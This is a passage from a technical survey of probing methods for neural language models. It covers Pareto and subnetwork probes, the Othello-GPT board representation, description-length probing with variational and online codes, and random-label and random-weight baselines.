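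"Pareto Probing" tested BERT against simpler representations in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. FastText gives each word a single learned vector regardless of context, and a one-hot representation only records which word it is. For part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at least one of these two beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm.

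This is weaker evidence against BERT than it looks. Training adjusts the one-hot vectors along with the probe, while BERT's vectors stay frozen, and the penalty applies only to W. Since the score depends on the product of W and the vector, training can shrink W and enlarge the vectors without changing any predictions. Much of the one-hot probe's complexity can therefore go unmeasured. Even when both representations are frozen, the one with larger values needs smaller weights, unless the representations are rescaled first. Rank doesn't depend on scale, and it gives a different result. In Finnish, fastText has a hypervolume of 0.90 and BERT 0.86 under the nuclear norm, but under rank BERT leads by 0.80 to 0.78. BERT also leads under rank in Basque, English and Marathi. Pimentel and colleagues say that measuring a probe's complexity is an open problem.

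Their other conclusion is that the tasks were too easy. Looking up each word's most common tag in the training data gets 86% of the English tags right, so a good representation of context has little room to show its worth. They recommend full dependency parsing, in which the parser assembles the predicted heads into a tree. These are the hypervolumes for parsing, with shuffled labels as the measure of complexity:

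| Language | One-hot | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In English, BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 on part-of-speech labelling to 0.17 on parsing, but in Marathi fastText stays ahead. A harder task still needs a capable probe. When probe complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors still do best on parsing if the probe has to be very simple, and linear probes can't match MLPs.

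### Probes that add few parameters or none

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) switch off parts of BERT until what remains performs the task, instead of adding a hidden layer on top of the model. They multiply each of BERT's weights by a mask between 0 and 1, and train only the masks and a linear output layer.

Gradient descent can't directly learn a choice between on and off, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. For each mask, they draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute

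S = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply S moves towards either end, and θ is what the probe learns. Raising θ makes it more likely that the weight stays on. The stretching in the second line means that Z is exactly 0 whenever S is below about 0.08, and exactly 1 whenever S is above about 0.92. A penalty on masks above zero encourages the probe to switch off as much as it can. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses this method, rounding each mask to 0 or 1 after training.

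By default, Cao and colleagues use one mask for each neuron, which switches all its incoming weights on or off together. They compare this probe with an MLP probe on three versions of BERT: the trained model, one with random weights above its word vectors, and one with random word vectors as well. The table gives accuracy for parts of speech, the percentage of words attached and labelled correctly for parsing, and an F1 score for finding names.

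| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random above word vectors | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

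Cao and colleagues write that the subnetwork probe is better at finding properties and worse at learning tasks by itself. The table supports the first claim for all three tasks, but it clearly supports the second only for names in the entirely random network. For parts of speech, the subnetwork probe does slightly better than the MLP on both random networks. On all three tasks, though, the subnetwork probe separates the trained network from the random ones by a wider margin than the MLP does.

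They also count the bits needed to describe each probe. With a single mask for each of 72 weight matrices, the subnetwork probe needs 72 bits and still does well on tagging and parsing, while the MLP's accuracy drops sharply at around 20,000 bits. However, the 72 bits don't include the trained output layer that both probes share.

A more basic problem is that a subnetwork probe, unlike an ordinary probe, reads what BERT computes with parts removed, and the full model may never do that calculation. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masking alone taught an image classifier new tasks, so training a mask can add an ability as well as uncover an existing one. Even one mask per neuron involves about 55,000 binary choices. Their random networks guard against this to some extent, since a mask that could teach any network the task would have done well there too.

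Some probes have no trained parameters. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) uses the task BERT was originally trained on, filling in hidden words. The method hides one word, then hides a second as well, and measures how much this changes BERT's representation of the first. Repeating this for all pairs gives a table of how strongly the words affect each other, from which an algorithm builds a syntax tree. Because no classifier is trained, the probe can't memorise the answers. However, it finds only relations between words, and only if they show up as influence on a prediction. Testing for a tag such as "noun" would need a different method.

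### The Othello board that linear probes missed

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games. The network was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers used probes to test whether the network's activations represented the state of the board.

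The probes classified each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network. MLP probes brought the error down to 1.7%. Their error never fell below 25.4% on the untrained network, so the probes alone could not account for the low error on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

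*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the linear probes as close to random. A rough calculation suggests that they detected which squares were occupied but did little better than chance on colour. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, and a linear function of the moves can determine whether a square is occupied. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would have an error rate of 23.5%, and the linear probes' error rate was barely lower.

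Linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled the discs "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white never got above 75.0% in the same tests.

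To see why the labels matter so much, let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = s × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. The network encodes s along a direction that a linear probe can find. To get the colour, a probe has to multiply s by t, which is the same-sign rule that no linear probe can express and an MLP can. Relabelling the discs moves this multiplication from the probe into the labels. Two linear probes for colour, one for black's turns and one for white's, should have worked as well, because t is constant within each.

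Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses this encoding by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations, to make it treat a disc as flipped. They then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, about the same as the 0.12 from more complicated edits based on MLP probes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear encoding of the board in a one-layer network, but that network did not use it to choose moves.

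With a stricter baseline, a researcher using linear probes would have been more confident in the false conclusion that Othello-GPT did not track the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the board from a summary of the moves that records who played on each square but ignores flips. This baseline got about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black and white reached only 74.5%, and an MLP 89.2%, although Garg trained both on less data than the original study did. With the relative labels, Garg's linear probe reached 98.6%.

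A linear probe tests two claims at once, that the network encodes a property and that the encoding is linear in the property as the researcher defines it. If the probe succeeds and the usual baselines fail, the result supports both claims. If the probe fails, either claim may be false. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model, and add that whether an encoding is linear can depend on the choice of property. For example, if a network that computes gravity stored the square of the distance between two objects, we could call this a non-linear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of the squared distance used in Newton's formula.

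### Checking a linear result with a larger probe

Many researchers still start with linear probes and use an MLP as a check. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which model did better and how accuracy changed across layers. Using an MLP can also change the conclusion. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts whether a model will succeed from its activations before it starts writing. For one open-weight model set to reason at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and an MLP 0.76. But when the probes had to predict the success rate itself, the MLP deteriorated more than the linear probe, so the signal had not simply become non-linear.

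*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports ten combinations of model and task in which a vector steered the model towards the right answer, but a simple readout, which applied the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations, did not reveal that answer. An MLP probe found it in five of the ten. These results were accepted only after a control task had ruled out memorisation. The same control had exposed the false success on object colour.

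Larger probes also need more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compares probes for social bias in six language models, using samples of 300. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC in only four of 72 settings, and a non-linear support vector machine never did. At that sample size, an MLP's failure to find structure is weak evidence that the structure is absent.

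A positive control helps show whether a probe could have found a signal. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) looked in two language models for a general signal that a source's statistics were invalid, by training probes on one subject area and testing them on another. Linear probes (AUC 0.52 to 0.56) and MLPs (0.53 to 0.55) both scored near chance. The same kind of MLP reached 0.67 and 0.84 on a signal about the source's methodology, which does carry over between subject areas. This makes the null result more credible, because it shows that the MLP can find a signal of this sort. But linear probes scored 0.83 and 0.92 on methodology, so the MLP was the weaker detector and could have missed a faint non-linear signal.

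## How does description length charge a probe for its complexity?

A researcher who restricts a probe has to decide in advance how much complexity to allow. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the probe be large but count its complexity against it. They measure the probe's errors and its complexity in bits and add them to get the codelength. A shorter codelength is better.

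The idea comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019) write in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the best explanation for data comes from "the shortest description of that data". Voita and Titov took their two ways of computing the codelength from *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), which applied them to image classifiers.

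### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

Imagine that Alice has representations h₁ to hₙ and their correct labels y₁ to yₙ, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Nobody needs to build the transmission system, because only the length of the message matters.

With four possible tags, Alice could encode each label in two bits, as 00, 01, 10 or 11. This uniform code takes n log₂ K bits for n labels and K classes.

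She can do better if she and Bob share a probe that predicts the tags. Suppose that for some word the probe gives a probability of 1/2 to noun, 1/4 to verb, and 1/8 each to adjective and adverb. Alice can then use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob can tell where each one ends. Each has a length of −log₂ of the tag's probability, and if the probabilities are right, she will spend 1.75 bits on average. Over the whole dataset the cost is

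L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

which is the probe's cross-entropy, added up over all labels. Probabilities are rarely such neat fractions, but by coding the labels together Alice needs at most about one extra bit for the entire message.

The sender can't make every codeword short. The sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all codewords, where ℓ is the length of each, must not exceed 1, so shortening one eventually means lengthening another. A confident mistake therefore gives the correct tag a long codeword. If the probe assigns that tag a probability of one in a million, its codeword is about 20 bits long, ten times as long as under the uniform code.

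Alice and Bob could ignore the representations and encode the labels using only how common each one is, which takes H(Y) bits per label. On average, no probe can use the representations to reduce this by more than the mutual information I(Y; h).

### Why Alice has to pay for the probe

The explanation so far assumes that Bob has the same probe as Alice, but he can't train it because he has no labels. A fair description length has to include the probe, because otherwise Alice could train an enormous one that memorised every label. Its cross-entropy would be close to zero and she would have almost nothing left to send, but only because the probe's weights already stored the labels.

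The most direct solution is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights θ and then the labels:

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ, θ)

Sending every weight as a 32-bit number would take far more bits than sending the labels with the uniform code. The MLP in the tagging example has 1,045,000 weights, which would take about 33 million bits. The uniform code needs about 5.2 million bits for all 950,028 labels in the training data that Voita and Titov use.

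Most of those 33 million bits are wasted, because a probe rarely needs its weights to so many digits. Alice and Bob can agree to round each weight to a precision ε. They can also agree on a prior α, a distribution that says which values are likely before anyone has seen the labels. Sending m weights then costs

L(θ) = −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ)

As *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, the prior alone doesn't define a code, because a density at an exact value is not a probability. The weights must also be rounded to some step size ε, and halving ε adds one bit for every weight. Using the same precision for all weights is wasteful, since some matter much more than others.

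### The variational code: why uncertain weights are cheap

The variational code gives each weight its own precision. Instead of a single value, training finds a distribution β for each weight, usually a bell curve with its own centre and width. The codelength is

L = KL(β ‖ α) + average over β of [−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ, θ)]

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far β is from the prior. The second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from β.

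Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and training moves the centre to 1. If the probe needs the weight to within about 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.01), the KL term is 6.6 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, the term is 1.2 bits. A weight that training leaves exactly at the prior adds 0 bits, because Alice has nothing to tell Bob about it.

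A rough value takes fewer digits to write down than an exact one, and the bits-back argument makes this intuition formal. Alice draws the weights at random from β, using unrelated bits that she wanted to send Bob anyway as her source of randomness. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can work out β by running the same training procedure, and then recover the bits she used to choose the weights. Since he has now received those bits too, Alice subtracts them from the description length. Drawing from a wider β uses more random bits, so she subtracts more. The precision ε cancels out in this subtraction.

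A wide β saves bits on a weight, but if the probe's predictions depend on that weight, it also makes them worse, and the labels then take more bits to encode. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and labels, so it uses more bits on a weight only if that saves at least as many on the labels. Voita and Titov use a prior, from earlier work on network compression, that also favours removing whole hidden units. This means the researcher no longer has to choose the size of the hidden layer by hand, as Hewitt and Liang did.

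Blier and Ollivier show how this charge works on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With the real labels, the weights took up about half of the codelength. When they gave each image a random label, the number of bits used for the weights fell to zero and the total codelength approached that of the uniform code. Storing a random label in the weights takes as many bits as sending it directly, so memorising the labels doesn't shorten the code.

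Memorising can shorten the message in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each word keeps the same label throughout. But Alice still has to send the label of each word type in some form. With 10,000 word types and 45 equally likely labels, that takes 10,000 × log₂ 45, or about 55,000 bits on average, whatever probe she uses. On the real task she may need fewer bits, because a representation that groups nouns together lets the probe label many words with one rule.

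### The online code: paying through early mistakes

The online code, also known as the prequential code, avoids sending weights altogether. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the form of the probe, its starting weights, the training procedure and a division of the data into blocks. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. Because they follow the same procedure with the same random seed, they get identical probes.
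3. Alice uses this probe to code the next block of labels.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, training on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, and θₛ stands for the weights after training on the first tₛ labels, the codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁ | their representations, θₛ)

where the sum runs from s = 1 to S − 1. The complexity of the probe enters only through its mistakes. A probe that needs many examples to find the pattern codes the early blocks badly, and those bits stay in the total even if it later becomes very accurate.

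The online codelength therefore summarizes the learning curve. If we plot the loss on the next block against the number of training labels, the codelength is the area under the resulting steps. Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the training data to 1% before their untrained network fell far behind, but the online code automatically includes results at small data sizes.

Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1% of the data. Each later block roughly doubles the total amount sent, and the last block is the second half of the data. On the tagging task, Alice therefore sends the first 950 or so labels with the uniform code, and she sends the last half of the labels using a probe trained on the first half.

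The standard probes in that study lower their learning rate and stop training according to their loss on separate development data, which for tagging contain 40,117 labels. If the probes in the online code follow the same rule, Bob needs those labels too, and the codelength doesn't include them. Every representation benefits from the same labels, so comparisons may well still hold, but the total is then not quite the length of a message that Bob could decode without already having any labels.

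### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Alice has 1,000 labels in four classes, divided into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. She sends the labels once to a Bob who has representation A and once to a Bob who has representation B.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing (uniform code) | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
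| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.5 | 50 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.3 | 60 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.2 | 120 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Total | | | 430 | | 920 |

The uniform code would need 2,000 bits for all the labels. Voita and Titov define compression as the uniform codelength divided by the actual one, which gives about 4.7 for A and 2.2 for B.

Now suppose that a probe trained on all 1,000 labels has a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits per label on those same labels, with either representation. Someone who looked only at the final probes might call A and B equally good. But if Bob had been given the final probe, the labels would have cost only 100 bits. The rest is what it cost Alice to get him to that point, and Voita and Titov interpret it as the cost of the model:

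implied model cost = online codelength − cross-entropy of the final probe

This quantity is 330 bits for A and 820 for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the area between the learning curve and the final loss, so a simple model is one a learner picks up quickly.

A low implied model codelength, which is the online codelength minus the final cross-entropy, can mean that the probe learned nothing. If a representation contained no information about the labels and the probe kept assigning equal probability to all four classes, the online codelength and the final cross-entropy for 1,000 labels would both be 2,000 bits. The implied model codelength would then be zero. This value can therefore be interpreted only alongside the total codelength.

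### Is the implied model cost really the cost of the model?

In the example, 190 of A's 330 bits come from the first block, which took 200 bits with the uniform code and would have taken 10 with the final probe. Bob hadn't trained anything yet, so those 190 bits reflect the agreed schedule at least as much as the probe's complexity.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) raise a more general problem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. Dividing the online code's total length into a part for the labels and a part for the model is only a heuristic, because every bit Alice sends encodes a label and none encodes a weight. They prove that, under certain conditions, the number of bits attributed to the model is on average at least the number needed to describe the trained weights with a code suited to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The number attributed to the model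 can be larger because it also includes the extra bits that poor predictions add along the way.

One condition is that the final model fits its training labels well enough. In experiments on images, three of 99 networks had a negative implied cost, which is impossible for a length, and all three fitted even their training data badly. The condition can also fail when a model memorises so strongly that its weights nearly identify the labels. This is a problem for probing because memorisation is one of the things a researcher most wants to measure.

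The result also depends on which loss we subtract from the online codelength. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final model's loss on new data instead of its loss on the training data. The difference is greatest for a probe that memorises random labels drawn separately for each of 1,000 examples. If each label carries two bits, the online codelength would be about 2,000 bits at best, because earlier labels don't help predict later ones. The final training loss would be close to zero, so subtracting it would imply a model cost of about 2,000 bits. The loss on new data would be at least two bits per label, so the excess description length would be about zero, or negative if the probe had become overconfident.

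Both answers are reasonable, since the probe has stored a great deal and learned nothing that generalises. But the second measure wouldn't detect memorisation in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because memorised labels also reduce the loss on new data there.

### What Alice and Bob have to agree on

The codelength depends on everything Alice and Bob agree on before she sends the first label. With a different probe or training procedure, the same representations and labels will give a different codelength.

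The codelength depends most obviously on the probe family. For labels that follow the same-sign rule, the message stays long with a linear probe, while an MLP may shorten it considerably. With the variational code, researchers must also choose the prior and the kind of distribution allowed for β. A poor choice makes the codelength too long, because the variational codelength is an upper bound on the Bayesian codelength, which averages over all possible weights.

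With the online code, the learning algorithm takes the place of the prior. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that any way of updating the model is allowed, provided it uses only data already sent. Donoway and colleagues note that a high learning rate might produce a better final model but a longer code, because the early predictions are worse. Marty and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm can have knowledge of the task built in. If Alice and Bob started with a probe already trained to tag words from the same network, the codelength would be tiny, and it would be a poor measure of how hard the tags were to learn.

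Using the same algorithm for every representation is necessary but may not make the comparison fair. A learning rate that works well for one representation can be much too low for another with smaller numbers, and the second will get a longer code even if its structure is just as simple. Large probes can also overfit the first few blocks and do worse on them than the uniform code. One of Blier and Ollivier's image networks used fewer bits than the uniform code for new labels after 1,000 examples, but its total code length was not shorter until 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this problem by letting Alice and Bob switch between models during the transmission.

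The block schedule changes the result even when the probes stay the same. If Alice and Bob in the worked example skip the boundary at 100 and use the uniform code for the first 200 labels, A's code is 580 bits long and B's is 940. B's code is then 1.6 times as long as A's, instead of more than twice as long. The order of the examples also matters, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for every comparison or averaging over several orders.

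The amount of data also affects the compression. After the first 400 labels in the original schedule, the codelength is 310 bits for A and 620 for B, compared with 800 for the uniform code. This gives compressions of 2.6 and 1.3 instead of 4.7 and 2.2. Later critics of the method have emphasized this dependence on the amount of data.

The variational and online codes can give different description lengths. In classical statistics, under strong assumptions, both the Bayesian and the online code end up adding about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter for n examples, or 10 bits for a million examples. Neural networks usually violate those assumptions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 89,000 bits and their best online code took 45,300. Voita and Titov found much closer agreement between the codes for their probes, and suggest that the earlier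 gap may be due to the particular variational method used.

Later studies compute the online code in other ways. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, train a probe to predict whether a language model took its answer from the supplied text or from memory, using a few word-importance scores from an explanation method as input. They encode each label with a probe trained on all the earlier examples, without dividing the data into large blocks. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a forecasting model, updates its probe on each new batch mixed with some older examples, instead of retraining it on everything sent so far. Both procedures are valid online codes as long as Bob can repeat them, but their codelengths are not comparable with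 each other or with Voita and Titov's.

Blier and Ollivier use the inverse of Voita and Titov's compression ratio, so their best result on MNIST, 4,100 bits instead of 199,000, appears as 0.02 rather than about 49. Both ratios compare the code length with that of a uniform code, so unbalanced labels can produce compression even if the representation contributes nothing. If 90% of the labels belong to one of two classes, coding them by frequency alone takes 0.47 bits per label instead of 1, a compression of about 2.1 by Voita and Titov's ratio.

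## Does description length tell real structure from random baselines?

Voita and Titov tested their two codes against two baselines, one with random labels and one with random network weights. If codelength measures structure in the representation, it should be much longer for both baselines than for real labels on a trained network, even where the accuracies are close.

### Random labels on ELMo

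They reused Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task, in which every word type keeps one random tag. Their main probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a kind that memorises random labels well. The table includes ELMo's layer 0, which holds the word vectors before ELMo adds context. Accuracies are in per cent and codelengths in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Variational code: real | Variational code: random | Online code: real | Online code: random |
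|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels take 64% more bits with the variational code. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct at this layer and accuracy is not. But the accuracies also make sense. The layer-0 vector for "love" is the same in every sentence, so a probe can at best give the word its most common tag. The control task never needs context, so this limit doesn't apply to it, but accuracy doesn't measure how much the probe had to store.

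They also write that the codes for random labels are at least twice as long as those for real ones. This is true at layers 1 and 2, where the random-label codes are five to six times as long, but at layer 0 the ratio is only 1.6 or 1.7, depending on the code. Some of the gap comes from the control task, because Alice has to send a label for every word type whatever the representation.

Because the variational method removes hidden units, the size of the remaining probe is a second measure of complexity. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the numbers of inputs and hidden units left after training:

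| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

At every layer, the probes for random tags have about seven times as many weights between their remaining units as the probes for real tags. This count includes the weights that lead to the 45 tags. On layer 1, the probe for real tags has about 40,000 weights, fewer than a linear probe on all 1,024 inputs would have.

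Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on random labels than on real ones; the exceptions were the two with 50 units per layer. The real labels took fewer bits than the random ones with all ten probes and both codes. At layers 1 and 2, every probe was more accurate on the real labels.

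They describe codelength as stable across these settings and accuracy as unstable, but both are stable for the real tags and unstable for the random tags. For the real tags at layer 0, accuracy stays between 93.5% and 93.7%, and the variational codelength between 159 and 163 kilobits. For the random tags at layer 1, the online codelength ranges from 477 to 790 kilobits and is longest for the smallest probes, which are worse at memorising. The choice of probe therefore affects the size of the gap between real and random tags, but not which tags get the shorter code.

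The random seed, which sets a probe's starting weights, can also change the ranking of layers by accuracy. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38% on layer 1 and 97.48% on layer 2. Across the five seeds tested, the codelength was clearly shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2.

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity figures put layer 2 ahead instead. Random tags take 470 kilobits at layer 1 and 612 at layer 2, which fits their explanation that word identity is easier to read from layer 1. That may also be partly why real tags take fewer bits there. Subtracting the real codelength from the random one, much as selectivity subtracts accuracies, also favors layer 2, with a difference of 509 kilobits compared with 385 at layer 1. Codelength gives a more repeatable ranking than accuracy, but that doesn't settle which layer represents parts of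 speech better.

### Random weights on seven tasks

For the second baseline, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices. They kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison tests only what the trained upper layers add.

The experiments used edge probing, in which the probe sees only the vectors for one or two marked spans of a sentence. In the seven tasks, the probe had to identify a word's part of speech, a phrase's type, the grammatical link between two words, the kind of thing a name refers to, the role a phrase plays in an action, whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), and the relation between two nouns. Each cell in the table gives the result for the trained network first and the random one second.

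| Task | Accuracy, layer 1 | Variational, layer 1 | Variational, layer 2 | Online, layer 1 | Online, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 252 / 273 | 192 / 294 | 216 / 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 719 / 875 | 570 / 1081 | 680 / 1074 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 94 / 103 | 74 / 106 | 82 / 106 |
| Names | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 34 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 35 | 26 / 35 |
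| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 228 / 306 | 272 / 306 | 212 / 365 | 245 / 363 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 51 / 65 | 55 / 65 |
| Relations | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 8.6 / 11.7 |

The trained network has the shorter code in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception is coreference at layer 2, where the variational code takes 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. Some other gaps are small. For example, the variational code for parts of speech at layer 2 is only 8% longer for the random network.

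Voita and Titov argue that accuracy makes trained and random networks look too similar. But their accuracies, 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, look close mainly because both are near 100%. The error rate almost doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%, while the variational code gets 31% longer and the online code 53%. At layer 1, the error rate grows by a larger factor than the variational codelength on all seven tasks. Codelength therefore adds less here than it does with random labels, where accuracy and codelength can support opposite conclusions.

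The pruned probes show a similar pattern. For parts of speech at layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers keep 42 and 172 units on the trained network and 50 and 228 on the random one. For names, they keep 16 and 35 units on the trained network and 18 and 36 on the random one. These differences are much smaller than those between real and random labels.

Voita and Titov write that the random network's compression improves over layer 0 by at most half as much as the trained network's, but this depends on the code. With the online code, the claim holds for all seven tasks at layer 1. For parts of speech, compression rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 in the random network and 58.8 in the trained one, gains of 14.0 and 34.3. With the variational code, the gains for parts of speech at layer 1 are 18.0 and 30.6, so the random network gains 59% as much as the trained one. The claim also fails narrowly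 for dependencies at that layer, at 54%, and it fails for five of the seven tasks at layer 2.

The result also depends on the unit. If we count bits saved instead of compression, the random network saves 168 kilobits on parts of speech with the online code, which is 62% of the 270 kilobits the trained network saves. Compression has the codelength in the denominator, so it magnifies differences between short codes.

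Two other general statements have exceptions. For coreference, the online code takes 65 kilobits on the random contextual layers and 60 on the word vectors alone (layer 0), although the random layers are supposed to be better. For names and relations, the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 of the trained network than at layer 1, although layer 2 is supposed to be worse on every task. The two codes agree on most of the large differences but sometimes disagree on the small ones.

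### Were the test data to blame?

Trained and random networks might also get similar accuracies because the test is too easy. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) searched 17 edge-probing datasets for items that a probe could answer from memory. For example, if "Google" appears in the training data only as an organisation, a probe can label it correctly in the test without using its context.

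They trained linear probes and one-layer MLPs on the top layer of BERT and of RoBERTa, a closely related model, and on randomly initialised copies of both. They then removed the memorisable items from the test data and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell further for the random networks in 11 of the 17 datasets. The table shows results for the MLP on BERT, in per cent. The accuracies before filtering are calculated from the reported drops.

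| Dataset | Share of test items removed | Before: trained / random | After: trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 97.1 / 82.9 | 84.3 / 48.8 |
| Names (OntoNotes) | 70.5 | 89.3 / 59.7 | 84.6 / 38.5 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32.1 | 84.6 / 59.8 | 80.3 / 51.1 |
| Relations (SemEval) | 3.4 | 65.5 / 26.1 | 65.0 / 26.0 |

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test data largely explain why trained and random networks seemed so similar, and that ordinary probes can separate them once the biased items are removed. With the MLP, the trained network does better than the random one on every filtered dataset. With the linear probe there are exceptions. On a test of ambiguous pronouns, BERT scores 48.4% and its random copy 49.7%, so neither does better than chance.

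The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. Filtering widens the gap for parts of speech from 14 points to 35, so memorisation was hiding part of the difference, but 14 points was already a clear gap. For relations, filtering removes almost nothing and the gap stays at 39 points, so biased test items can't explain why it is so much larger than the 6 points that Voita and Titov found on the same task with ELMo.

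The choice of random network is a more likely explanation. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the whole model. Cao and colleagues tried both kinds of baseline with BERT, and randomising the word vectors along with the other weights lowered an MLP probe's part-of-speech accuracy by another 17 points. The first two studies also differ in their models and probes, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

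The part-of-speech filter may not match its definition. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define an item as memorisable if it appears in the training data with only one label, and report that 97.1% of the Penn Treebank test words are memorisable. If so, giving every word its most common tag should get about 97% right, but Zhang and Bowman's version of that method got about 90%. The 97.1% figure is closer to the share of test words that appear in the training data at all. Either way, filtering leaves only about 1,600 words. If most of them are new, the filtered test mainly measures whether a probe can tag words absent from its training data. This is a good way to rule out memorised labels, but it covers a small and unusual part of the language.

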